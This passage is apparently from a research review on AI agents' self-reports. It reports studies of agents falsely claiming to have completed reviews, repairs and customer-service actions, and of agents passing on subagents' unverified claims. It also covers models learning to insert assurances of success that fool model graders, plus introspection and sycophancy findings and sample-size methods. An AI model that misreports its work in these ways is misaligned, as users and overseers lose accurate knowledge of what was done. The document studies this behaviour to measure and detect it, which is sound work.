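Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the 774 incomplete runs into overclaims, omissions and admissions. It saw the agent's reply and saved report alongside a list of the files the agent had and had not touched, so it only had to compare claims with the list. Smyth and colleagues collected eight verdicts on each run, and all eight agreed for 91.1% of runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report was an overclaim or an omission, which doesn't affect the combined figure of 80.4% for the two categories.

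Repeated verdicts measure only the judge model's consistency. The model could misinterpret a phrase like "cross-checked the 240 files" eight times in a row, so human labels for a sample of reports would be a better test of accuracy. Smyth and colleagues print quotations from 17 runs, which readers can assess for themselves. They chose the clearest cases, and for three combinations of job and verdict they found none clear enough to print.

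### Missed defects and the use of subagents

Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. (The paper's discussion describes this ratio as the chance of missing at least one defect, but the calculation uses the share of defects missed.) Agents missed 42.0% in runs with omissions. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects are hard to find. An admission doesn't improve the review, but users who see one know not to take a lack of reported defects as evidence that there are none.

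Unread material is the more direct cause of missed defects. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim doesn't cause the missed defect, and the different mix of jobs in each group also affects the ratio of 1.8.

An agent can also read a file without checking it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof, and in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. In those runs, the model also claimed to have checked the proof line by line and found a justification for every step, although the faulty step had none. Checking which files the agent opened would not detect this problem.

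In a further experiment with 1,200 runs, six models did the same jobs with subagents either required or prohibited. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

Smyth and colleagues emphasise that the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% without subagents to 93.8% with them. An incomplete review was therefore less likely to come with a warning, but the total number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The three Claude models account for most of the drop in warnings. Their reports disclosed the gap in 56 of 159 incomplete reviews without subagents and in only 10 of 85 with them.

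### False success in customer service and personal apps

A transcript of file reads doesn't show whether an action had the right result. Advani looked for false success in published runs of two benchmarks that check the final state. In tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, eight models served customers of a simulated airline, shop and telephone company, and failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for phrases that indicate completion, such as "successfully", or failure, such as "I cannot", and counted 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. False successes made up 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs.

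The share of failures that agents reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model that tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking that it had. The share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for shop tasks, but 3% for telephone company tasks, where the simulated customer can independently check whether the repair worked. Advani suggests that this outside check discourages false claims, but only one domain had such a check, so some other difference could be the cause.

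Human labels for 200 of the failures matched the phrase search's results 91.5% of the time, but the search doesn't identify what went wrong. An agent that cancels a booking against the airline's rules fails the task, but its message that it has cancelled the booking is true. Some of the 616 cases may therefore be accurate reports of actions the agent shouldn't have taken.

In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in apps such as those for music and payments, agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so there is no need to interpret their messages. Tests then check whether the recorded status is correct. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%). These runs are a selected group, because Advani excluded runs that stopped without a status and two types of agent that always record success. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are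 also old.

### Why confident messages mislead model judges

A company with thousands of runs a day might use another model to find failures in the transcripts. Advani tested five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, as judges of tau2-bench runs. Across all models and prompts, the highest AUC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help.

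The judge reads a transcript and does not see the final database. A refund of the wrong amount produces much the same confirmation as a correct one, so the judge has to work out what the agent should have done. Relying on the agent's closing message is easier. With every judge and prompt that Advani tried, honest failures looked more like failures than false successes did, although the agent had failed in both.

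That comparison doesn't separate the effect of a confident message from that of an open admission. When Advani rewrote honest closing messages in a confident style, roughly 20–25% of verdicts changed, which is more direct evidence that wording matters. But removing the closing message entirely raised Sonnet 4.5's AUC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges must have had other difficulties too.

Advani reports that judges also failed on AppWorld, with a best AUC of 0.54. This result means little because both groups in that test consisted of failed runs, so a perfect judge would have called all of them failures and scored about 0.5.

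A simple program that learned which words accompany false successes reached an AUC of 0.83 on tau2-bench, higher than the best judge's. Its AUC fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on shop tasks, or the reverse. Advani also reports that the program finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when each flags the same share of runs. That comparison is unfair to the judge, so the AUCs are a better guide. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the program's test and 45% in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, a judge that flags a tenth of all runs can find at most 22% of the false successes.

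### Progress reports during a task

Many harnesses use a signal from the model to decide whether to continue or stop. A wrong signal can end a job early, possibly with no user watching. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such signals at several points in a task. They told agents on tau2-bench's telephone tasks to end each message to the customer with a tag for the current stage: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. They then replayed each conversation in a fresh copy of the environment to find the correct tags.

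Many of the errors understated progress. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the correct stage at 87% or more of the checkpoints before they acted and after they finished, but at no more than 11.5% in between. For the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong mid-task tags named a stage that the agent had already passed. GPT-6 Astra was right at every mid-task checkpoint after the researchers removed formatting that their program could not read. After completion it was right only 48.1% of the time, because it still reported an earlier stage. So models don't always exaggerate their progress, and these tasks come from the same domain in which Advani found few false successes.

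Agents can lose this caution when their circumstances change. Wang and colleagues wrote scripted tasks with two steps, such as moving a meeting and then notifying the participants, and asked for a report after the first step, before the second was done. In one version, the agent still had the tool for the second step. In the other, the researchers removed the tool and added a note that another system would handle the remaining step. Across nine models, the rate of false reports of completion was 6.2% of checkpoints in the first version and 64.4% in the second.

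Part of the rise occurred because models supplied a tag more often, at 75.8% of checkpoints in the second version compared with 30.7% in the first. The share of supplied tags that wrongly indicated "completed" also rose, from about 20% to 85%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have used "completed" to mean, correctly, that it had nothing left to do. The harness would still stop, and nobody would notify the participants if the other system failed.

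The two changes were made at the same time, so the 64.4% figure doesn't show the effect of withdrawing the tool alone. In a follow-up with eight models, the researchers tested each change separately. Withdrawing the tool increased false completion for every model, and assigning the step elsewhere also increased it.

Asking the model again is a poor safeguard. Six models that had wrongly reported completion repeated the mistake in their answers to all 820 follow-up questions. But when three models had only left out the tag, they gave the correct stage 98% of the time when asked separately.

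### Inaccurate reports in everyday coding

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories and counted a problem when the developer objected to something the agent had done. Inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of these episodes, according to Smyth and colleagues. Tang and colleagues found that problems became less frequent overall, while inaccurate self-reports grew as a share of them. False reports may not have become more frequent, since other problems may have declined faster. The count also leaves out false reports that the developer believed.

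Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, addressed this gap by sampling reports whether or not anyone had objected to them. They compared 435 reports from real sessions with the transcripts that preceded them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.2%). This category is wider than overclaiming because it includes faulty technical explanations and claims that go beyond the evidence. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is weaker than having two people label them independently.

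Yang and colleagues also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent conceded. Overstated success accounted for 69.3% of the 339 claims they classified. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and told the user the tables would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it received because each began with a comment. Dealing with such a problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time.

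Their detector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, did much better than Advani's judges. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, while the same model scored about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Both versions could search the transcript for evidence on each claim, which is easier than judging whether a whole run succeeded. The detector also had a list of common errors written by the researchers who produced the answer key, so it might score lower against other people's labels.

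An agent's report that it completed its work may be very weak evidence that it did. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a study of agents that keep extending their own programs, found that agents reported completion without mentioning a shortcoming in 73% of successful steps and 52% of failed ones. If half of all steps succeed, a step with such a report has only a 58% chance of having succeeded.

Even truthful reports leave out a lot. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked questions about the state of 37 coding tasks, such as failed attempts and unresolved risks. Readers with the full record could answer 92.7% of the questions, while those with only the agent's reports could answer 52.0%.

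Of the failures in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which users had reported publicly, 679 (10.3%) were misreported actions. Users choose which failures to write about, so 10.3% is not the share of jobs in which agents misreport their actions.

Providers have begun to measure how accurately agents report their work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic acknowledges in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. Users can't compare two companies' models on these measures unless both companies run the same tests.

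### Why agents misreport their work

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of success. During training, a grader scores the model's attempts, and the model learns to produce what scores well. If the grader reads only the closing message, a false claim of completion scores as well as a true one and takes less work. Admitting that the work is unfinished may even lower the score. Advani's judges show how easily a model used as a grader could accept a false claim.

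Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues describe a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to insert assurances of success into its output, which raised its scores from a model judge without making it more accurate. OpenAI responded to o3's behaviour by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

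This behaviour could have developed without a grader being fooled. If the training tasks were short enough that models always finished them, always reporting the work as done would have earned the same reward as reporting it only when it was done. The two habits would produce different reports only on longer tasks that the model didn't finish. OverclaimBench can't distinguish this explanation from one in which the grader was fooled, and nobody has yet tested either by retraining one of these models with a different grader. GPT-6 Astra's reluctance to report completed telephone tasks as complete also fits poorly with a general drive to claim success.

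Lost context is a weaker explanation for most of these results. All the files for the largest OverclaimBench job would fill only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those agents had room for both the files and a record of what they had opened. In Xu and colleagues' study, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions when asked, including many that their reports had left unanswered, so they still had information that they had not reported. Lost context could matter more in jobs long enough for compaction, but these experiments did not isolate the effect of compaction.

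Agents can also report test results for a version they never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program had produced the required output in both test cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The claim may have been true of an earlier version.

Admissions fell when Smyth and colleagues required delegation, probably in part because main agents repeated subagents' claims without verifying them. A main agent that receives only a summary may not know which files its subagent skipped. If it then makes a false claim, it has failed to check the subagent's work but hasn't contradicted its own record. Unverified subagent claims can't be the main cause of overclaiming, though, because 276 of the 600 runs without subagents also ended in misleading reports.

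An agent can also pass unverified claims to its own later runs. In *From Language to Action*, Shaji, Huppertz and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated household robot a memory in which the controlling model recorded whether each task had succeeded. DeepSeek V3.1 recorded success every time, although about a quarter of its attempts to swap two objects had failed. Later runs could retrieve these records as examples to follow. The researchers suspect such mistakes are one reason the memory did not reliably improve results.

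Some false reports of success come from agents that believe their work is correct. *Multi-step SWE* found that agents usually stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. An agent that has misread a requirement will write tests with the same misreading, so its tests pass and it wrongly reports success. In other cases, the agent had seen evidence of a fault and dismissed it. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, ran a checking tool that flagged 11 parts of its program, and the agent judged them acceptable.

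## Whether a model can explain its behaviour or judge its own instructions

The developer can also ask her agent which effort setting it is using, why it patched the invoice template instead of the date function, and whether her instruction file makes it better at the job. It will probably answer all three questions fluently, but each answer needs a different kind of evidence. The effort setting is a single fact, which the harness may or may not have put in the model's context. The reason for the patch depends on the computation that produced that decision. The value of the instruction file is the difference between the agent's success rates with and without it, which can't be measured from a single run.

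### Settings

A model can state a fact about itself correctly without having observed it. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) gives the example "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI". This is true if GPT-4o writes it, but the model probably got it from its training data or its prompt. If a harness's system prompt names one model and a router sends the request to another, the second model may well repeat the name in the prompt. The model field in the API's response, which exposed the rerouted Codex requests in February 2026, is much better evidence of which model answered.

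In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) describe a model that correctly inferred its own temperature. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection, but not a model's description of how it wrote a poem or story. However, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model that has to write a "factual" sentence generally reports a low temperature, which suggests that it judges from the style of the text, as any reader could. It was therefore sensible of Claude to say, in Vanik's report, that it could not tell how deeply it was thinking.

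### What one run can show about a prompt

Measuring how well the instruction file works takes runs with it and runs without it. A conversation gives the model evidence from at most one run under one condition, and the agent may be wrong about the outcome of that run, as the developer's agent was in five of its ten November runs. The model must therefore base its verdict on something else, and it can draw on the large amount of general advice about writing instructions in its training data. A colleague who read the file could make the same sort of judgement, and the model's opinion deserves about as much weight as the colleague's.

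The model's report would deserve more weight if the model could observe something about itself that outsiders can't, such as how it would have acted without the file. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* illustrates it with hunger, which people feel directly in themselves but must infer in others from behaviour. Several groups have tested whether language models have anything similar.

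### Predicting their own behaviour

Binder and colleagues asked models about replies they had not yet written. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its reply to "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct answer was "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning first.

The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then fine-tuned a different model on the same number and kind of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new sets of questions. If a model knows its own behaviour only from examples, the other model should predict that behaviour equally well.

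Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own behaviour, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's accuracy on itself. Further training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed GPT-4o's behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although this training had included no questions about itself.

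These results are good evidence that a model can learn to report something about itself that another model can't learn from examples. But the ability is narrow. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even after it, they did no better than that when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of a reply. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model internally simulates its next word and then works out the property it was asked about, which would explain why it fails on longer replies.

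To judge an instruction file this way, the developer's agent would have to simulate how an entire repair would go without the file. Predicting its own next word perfectly would not be enough, because the repair would depend on search results and test output that the agent has never seen.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) also object, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, that Llama may be better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour simply because the two models differ in many ways. A fairer comparison would be with a near-copy of Llama. Their study used 21 open-weight models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

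The researchers used two measures of each model's preference between paired sentences, one grammatical and one not. The direct measure is the difference between the sentences' logprobs. If they are −20 and −23, the difference is 3, and the model is about 20 times as likely to produce the first sentence. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own logprobs better than they match the logprobs of a near-copy.

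The models mostly answered correctly, so they had understood the questions, but they showed no such advantage. The correlation between a model's answers and its own logprobs never exceeded 0.25. After Song and colleagues controlled for the similarity between models, a model's answers predicted its own logprobs no better than that similarity alone would suggest. The result was the same when the models chose between two possible next words, even in nonsense text with no correct answer.

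Song and colleagues tested models without special training and Binder and colleagues tested models with it, so both results can be right. The result without special training is probably the relevant one for a developer who uses a standard commercial model, although Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on untrained commercial models. In its 796 test items, a model has to, for example, predict one of the first ten words of its reply, or identify which of five phrasings of a question led to an answer it had given. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But the comparison did not include near-copies, so Song and colleagues' objection applies here too.

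In their most striking result, GPT-5.2 reasoned about each of several two-option ethical dilemmas in ten separate runs, then predicted, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers measured closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For example, if the model chose option A in 80% of reasoned runs, an immediate answer that gave A a 50% probability would have a divergence of 0.19, and a prediction of 70% would have one of 0.03.

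Naphade and colleagues conclude that this "definitively shows" access to long-term behaviour, which is too strong. Asking what the model would decide after careful thought may simply make its immediate answer more careful, and that wouldn't require the model to know anything about itself. In an open-weight model, they found that the predictive question spread attention over more of the dilemma, and they think this led to a broader analysis.

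### Noticing an injected concept

Researchers can also alter a model's internal state and test whether it detects the change. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes work of this kind that Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers it calculates between input and output, for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust". He subtracted the average for other words, leaving a pattern that represents "dust", then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought.

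A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection and named the concept before mentioning it in any other way. If the model had mentioned the concept earlier, its answer could have come from its own output. Across 50 different words, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer (stage of the calculation). In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections during unrelated yes-or-no questions did not produce more "yes" answers, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the successes.

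Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that the model may invent further details, such as calling the thought "overly intense". The results also depend heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it answered yes in 42% of trials with an injection and 20% without. Only two of the 50 replies in the injection trials suggested awareness of the injected concept.

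In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the researchers stopped the injection before asking about it, so the model had to rely on what it had stored from earlier text. With a simple question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percentage points. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injections at moderate rates without false alarms, and that detection was strongest in models that had been further trained to act as assistants.

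It is less clear what these models detect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that large open-weight models could often tell that something was wrong without being able to identify the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a condition that changed only the prompt, telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had done well on the original test, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The models may therefore have noticed something unusual without knowing whether it came from the text or from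 their activations.

Detecting an injection may also be easy. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B, an open-weight model, nine numbered sentences and disturbed its activations during one of them. The disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation. The model identified the right sentence 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. A simple classifier trained on the activations scored 99.1%. The classifier scored 98.3% early in the model's training, when the model's own answers were no better than guesses, and 37.2% on an untrained network.

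A strong disturbance therefore leaves a trace that a very simple method can detect, and a model can report the disturbance without being able to inspect its reasoning in general. Rubin and colleagues don't rule out introspection, because the model may not use the same trace as the classifier. But even the favourable results concern large, artificial disturbances, so they aren't evidence that an agent can detect how a sentence in its instruction file affects its chance of repairing an invoice.

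### Stated reasons

To test a model's explanation of an answer, researchers can add something to the prompt that influences the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, describes two early examples. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer always came first, and the models' later answers followed this pattern. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer in the prompts. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its final answer) mentioned them.

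Such experiments are convincing because the researchers know what changed. If a model answers A without a hint and reliably answers B with it, the hint caused the difference, whatever reasons the model gives. Failing to mention the hint needn't be deceptive, because the reasoning trace is text that the model generates, and a hint can affect the answer without appearing in it. Users of hosted models often can't read even the full trace, because the provider shows them only a summary.

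Lindsey found that a false explanation can depend on a real internal state. He inserted the word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1 where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional if Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into its activations before that point. It seems to have used those earlier activations to judge whether the word was its own, but its explanation was still wrong because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

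Singh and colleagues describe more favourable evidence from Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when making a decision. The models then reported those weights accurately, and the controls make it unlikely that they inferred them from the input. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have stored this knowledge during training instead of observing the decision as they made it. A report based on stored knowledge could still be useful, but it would describe how the model usually decides and might be wrong about a particular decision.

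When the developer asks her agent why it patched the template, the agent's answer may therefore be correct, partly correct or a plausible reconstruction. If the agent replies that a comment in the code warned against changing the date function, she can check that the comment exists and that the agent read it. She would have to remove the comment and rerun the task several times to find out whether it influenced the decision.

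### Forecasts of success

A model might be unable to explain its decisions and still predict accurately how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested this by asking agents to estimate their chances, and found them overconfident. Their estimates were less accurate after they had seen a proposed solution than before the work began. A finished solution may look convincing without being correct, so a developer can't assume that an agent's confidence becomes more reliable once it has done the work.

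In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of success before each attempt and could see how earlier attempts had turned out. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from this record, becoming less overconfident and making better decisions about which tasks to attempt, but many other models did not. An agent that starts each job with an empty context has no record of earlier outcomes unless the harness supplies one.

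An agent's predictions of its own success can also be accurate overall because it knows which tasks are harder, even if it can't tell which of its attempts at the same task will succeed. This weakness matters for judging prompts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured the two abilities separately, using small Qwen models on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks in text form. At each step, the agent stated its confidence that it would succeed. The table gives the AUC for the 7-billion-parameter model, which succeeded in only 20.1% of attempts. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

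| What the confidence has to distinguish | When the agent states it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks from harder ones | First three steps | 0.83 |
| Successful attempts from failed ones at the same task | First step | 0.53 |
| Successful attempts from failed ones at the same task | First three steps | 0.61 |
| Successful attempts from failed ones at the same task | All steps | 0.65 |

Among attempts at the same task, the number of steps taken so far had an AUC of 0.75, higher than that of the agent's stated confidence. In one test with sampling turned off, the agent gave an initial confidence of exactly 0.50 on every task. Larger models may do better, but testing an instruction file against no file requires comparing attempts at the same task, where the small model's confidence was least informative.

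### Ratings of prompts and their measured effects

*From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) compares a model's opinion of written instructions with their measured effect. The instructions were skills that models had extracted from records of earlier work. The researchers measured how much each skill changed an agent's performance, then showed GPT-5.4 the texts of two skills at a time and asked it to pick the better one. They left out pairs with nearly equal effects.

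GPT-5.4 picked the more useful skill in 46.4% of 151 pairs, no better than a coin toss. Where the effects differed by 5% or more, it was right only 15.8% of the time. The second figure may come from few pairs, since 3 out of 19 would give the same percentage, and pairs that share a skill are not independent. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that models systematically prefer bad instructions, but they do show that a capable model can judge a text helpful when it is less useful than the alternative. Useful skills in the study tended to contain specific remedies rather than general advice, so a judge with better criteria might do better.

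GPT-5.4 was judging unfamiliar texts that it had not used in its own work. The developer's agent has used her file but has never worked without it, so it has little basis for judging the file's effect. In experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, the agents' models wrote instruction files that presumably contained what they predicted would help, but success rates did not measurably improve. This also suggests that a model may be a poor judge of which instructions will help it.

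### Agreement with the user

If the developer asks, "Does my framework make you more careful?", the wording shows that she wrote the framework and hopes the answer is yes. Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is training on people's ratings of answers, because people often rate agreement highly.

This tendency makes praise very weak evidence that an instruction file helps. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model praises 95% of the files that help and 85% of those that don't. If half of all files help, praise raises the probability that a file helps from 50% to only about 53%. Criticism would be more informative, because the model gives it less often and it goes against what the user seems to want.

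A model's praise for a framework may also repeat the framework's own wording. If the framework tells the model that it is now in a "deep verification mode", the model can repeat that description when the user asks how it is working. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, a sentence about being obsessed with a concept was enough to make some models report an injected thought. This supports the concern but doesn't prove that the same happens with instruction files. Still, a report that closely follows the file's wording is weak evidence of any change in the model's work.

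If the developer wrote the file with the model's help, the model may also be biased towards the file. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* cites earlier findings that models recognise and favour their own writing, sometimes even when it is objectively worse. A new conversation removes the history of working on the file, but the model may still recognise its own style.

Asking a model whether it is being sycophantic is unlikely to solve the problem. Binder and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict whether it would change its answer after a user asked, "Are you sure?" It was right 74.5% of the time, against a 50% baseline, but GPT-4o, trained to make the same predictions about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. Llama had learned something about its tendency to change its answers, but it had no advantage over another model in predicting when it would do so.

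Provider updates can also change how much a model flatters. Kirgis and colleagues found that flattery and similar behaviour under one OpenAI alias fell sharply between August and October 2025. A developer who asked the model to judge the same framework in both months could have received different verdicts even if the framework's effect had not changed.

### Diagnosis as a hypothesis

A model's comments on a developer's instructions can still be useful. A model can identify conflicting rules, ambiguous terms or a reference to a folder that no longer exists. These are claims about the text, so the model can make them without privileged access to its own workings, and the developer can check them herself.

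A model's suggestions for improvement are less reliable. *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (2024) studied models that revised prompts after reflecting on another model's mistakes. They sometimes made sensible changes, but struggled to understand why the other model had failed and to find a suitable prompt in one revision. The other model also did not always follow the new instructions. Newer models may diagnose failures better than the much older ones in this study, but a revised prompt can still have unexpected effects.

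In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight models reflected on their failures in an open-ended task and tried again. All of them improved, with OpenAI's o3 going from a pass rate of 25.0% to 48.4%. However, no method of reflection prevented models from repeating the same kind of failure. Some second attempts would also have succeeded by chance, so correct diagnosis can't account for the whole improvement.

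*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a way to test such a diagnosis. One model grades writing and then analyses its own reasoning, but it may not suggest changes to its prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 uses this analysis to rewrite the prompt, and the researchers test the new prompt on examples that neither model has seen. In one version of the experiment, Opus receives only the analysis and an overall accuracy figure, with no individual examples. Under this test, the analysis is useful to the extent that it improves the prompt, even if the analysis doesn't accurately describe the model's computation.

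A model's diagnosis is most useful when the model can inspect code or logs. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 the relevant code, the model found the Claude Code bug that had discarded old reasoning, which human reviewers had missed. But the logs a model inspects may not contain the evidence it needs. Vanik's logs, for example, contained no direct evidence of how Anthropic was allocating computing power.

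The developer could therefore give her agent the transcripts of the five failed November runs and ask what they have in common. If it finds that in four of them the agent ran the tests in an old folder named in her instruction file, she can confirm this in the transcripts within minutes. But the successful runs may have used the same folder, so she should check those too before she blames the file. Even if they didn't, she would still need to run the task again with the corrected path to learn whether the success rate improves.

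## How to test whether a configuration changed or works

The developer has to compare success rates to learn whether the corrected path helps, and a suspected provider update needs the same kind of test. Suppose a team at her company uses one agent for many kinds of office work. In September the agent passed 80% of its checks on a set of test tasks, and the team kept the results. In November colleagues complain that the agent has got worse, so the team plans to rerun the tasks.

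### How many runs the comparison needs

The team should first decide how small a fall it needs to detect and how often it can accept a wrong answer. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed (the significance level). They also want an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the chosen size (the power). Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for detecting a fall from one success rate, p₁, to another, p₂. The version that looks for a change in either direction is:

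n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The result, n, is the number of runs in each batch. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The square brackets contain the chance variation of single runs, which for a fall from 80% to 65% is 0.16 + 0.2275, or 0.3875. Dividing this by 0.15² and multiplying by 7.85 gives about 135 runs each in September and November.

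Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run on a leading model at $5 to $15. The table uses that range.

| Fall from 80% to | Runs in each batch | Cost of both batches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | $360–1,080 |
| 65% | 135 | $1,350–4,050 |
| 70% | 290 | $2,900–8,700 |
| 75% | 1,100 | $11,000–33,000 |
| 77% | 2,900 | $29,000–87,000 |

The developer's own batches of ten were too small to reliably detect even the drop from 80% to 50% that she seemed to see. Cheaper models make larger batches much more affordable. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison of harnesses, a run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost 3 to 10 cents.

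If the difference is not significant, the team still can't conclude that nothing changed. Bhardwaj recommends three verdicts, "pass", "fail" and "inconclusive". In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to succeed more than 85% of the time and passes 90% of its test runs. After 50 or 100 runs, the 95% interval includes 85%, so the verdict is inconclusive, and it takes 200 runs to reach a pass.

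### Repeated runs of the same tasks

The formula assumes independent runs, as if the team picked a new task for each one, but the team has only 20 test tasks. Suppose that in September the agent always passed ten of them and passed the other ten 60% of the time, for an average of 80%. A hundred more runs of the invoice repair task would give a very precise pass rate for that task, but wouldn't show how well the agent updates customer records.

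Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of uncertainty. For M tasks with N runs each, the variance of the average success rate is:

variance = V/M + W/(M × N)

V is the variance of the tasks' true success rates, and W is the average over tasks of p(1 − p), the variation between runs. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the second term. In the team's example, V is 0.04 and W is 0.12. Running each task seven times gives 140 runs and a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 5.3 percentage points. Treating the 140 runs as independent would give 3.4 points. For estimating the agent's performance on office jobs in general, these runs are only as precise as single runs of 56 different tasks.

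In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the correct standard error is 7.3 points, but treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gives 2.5. The same mistake can arise when test questions come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated results for Anthropic's models on a reading test with many questions per passage and found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error.

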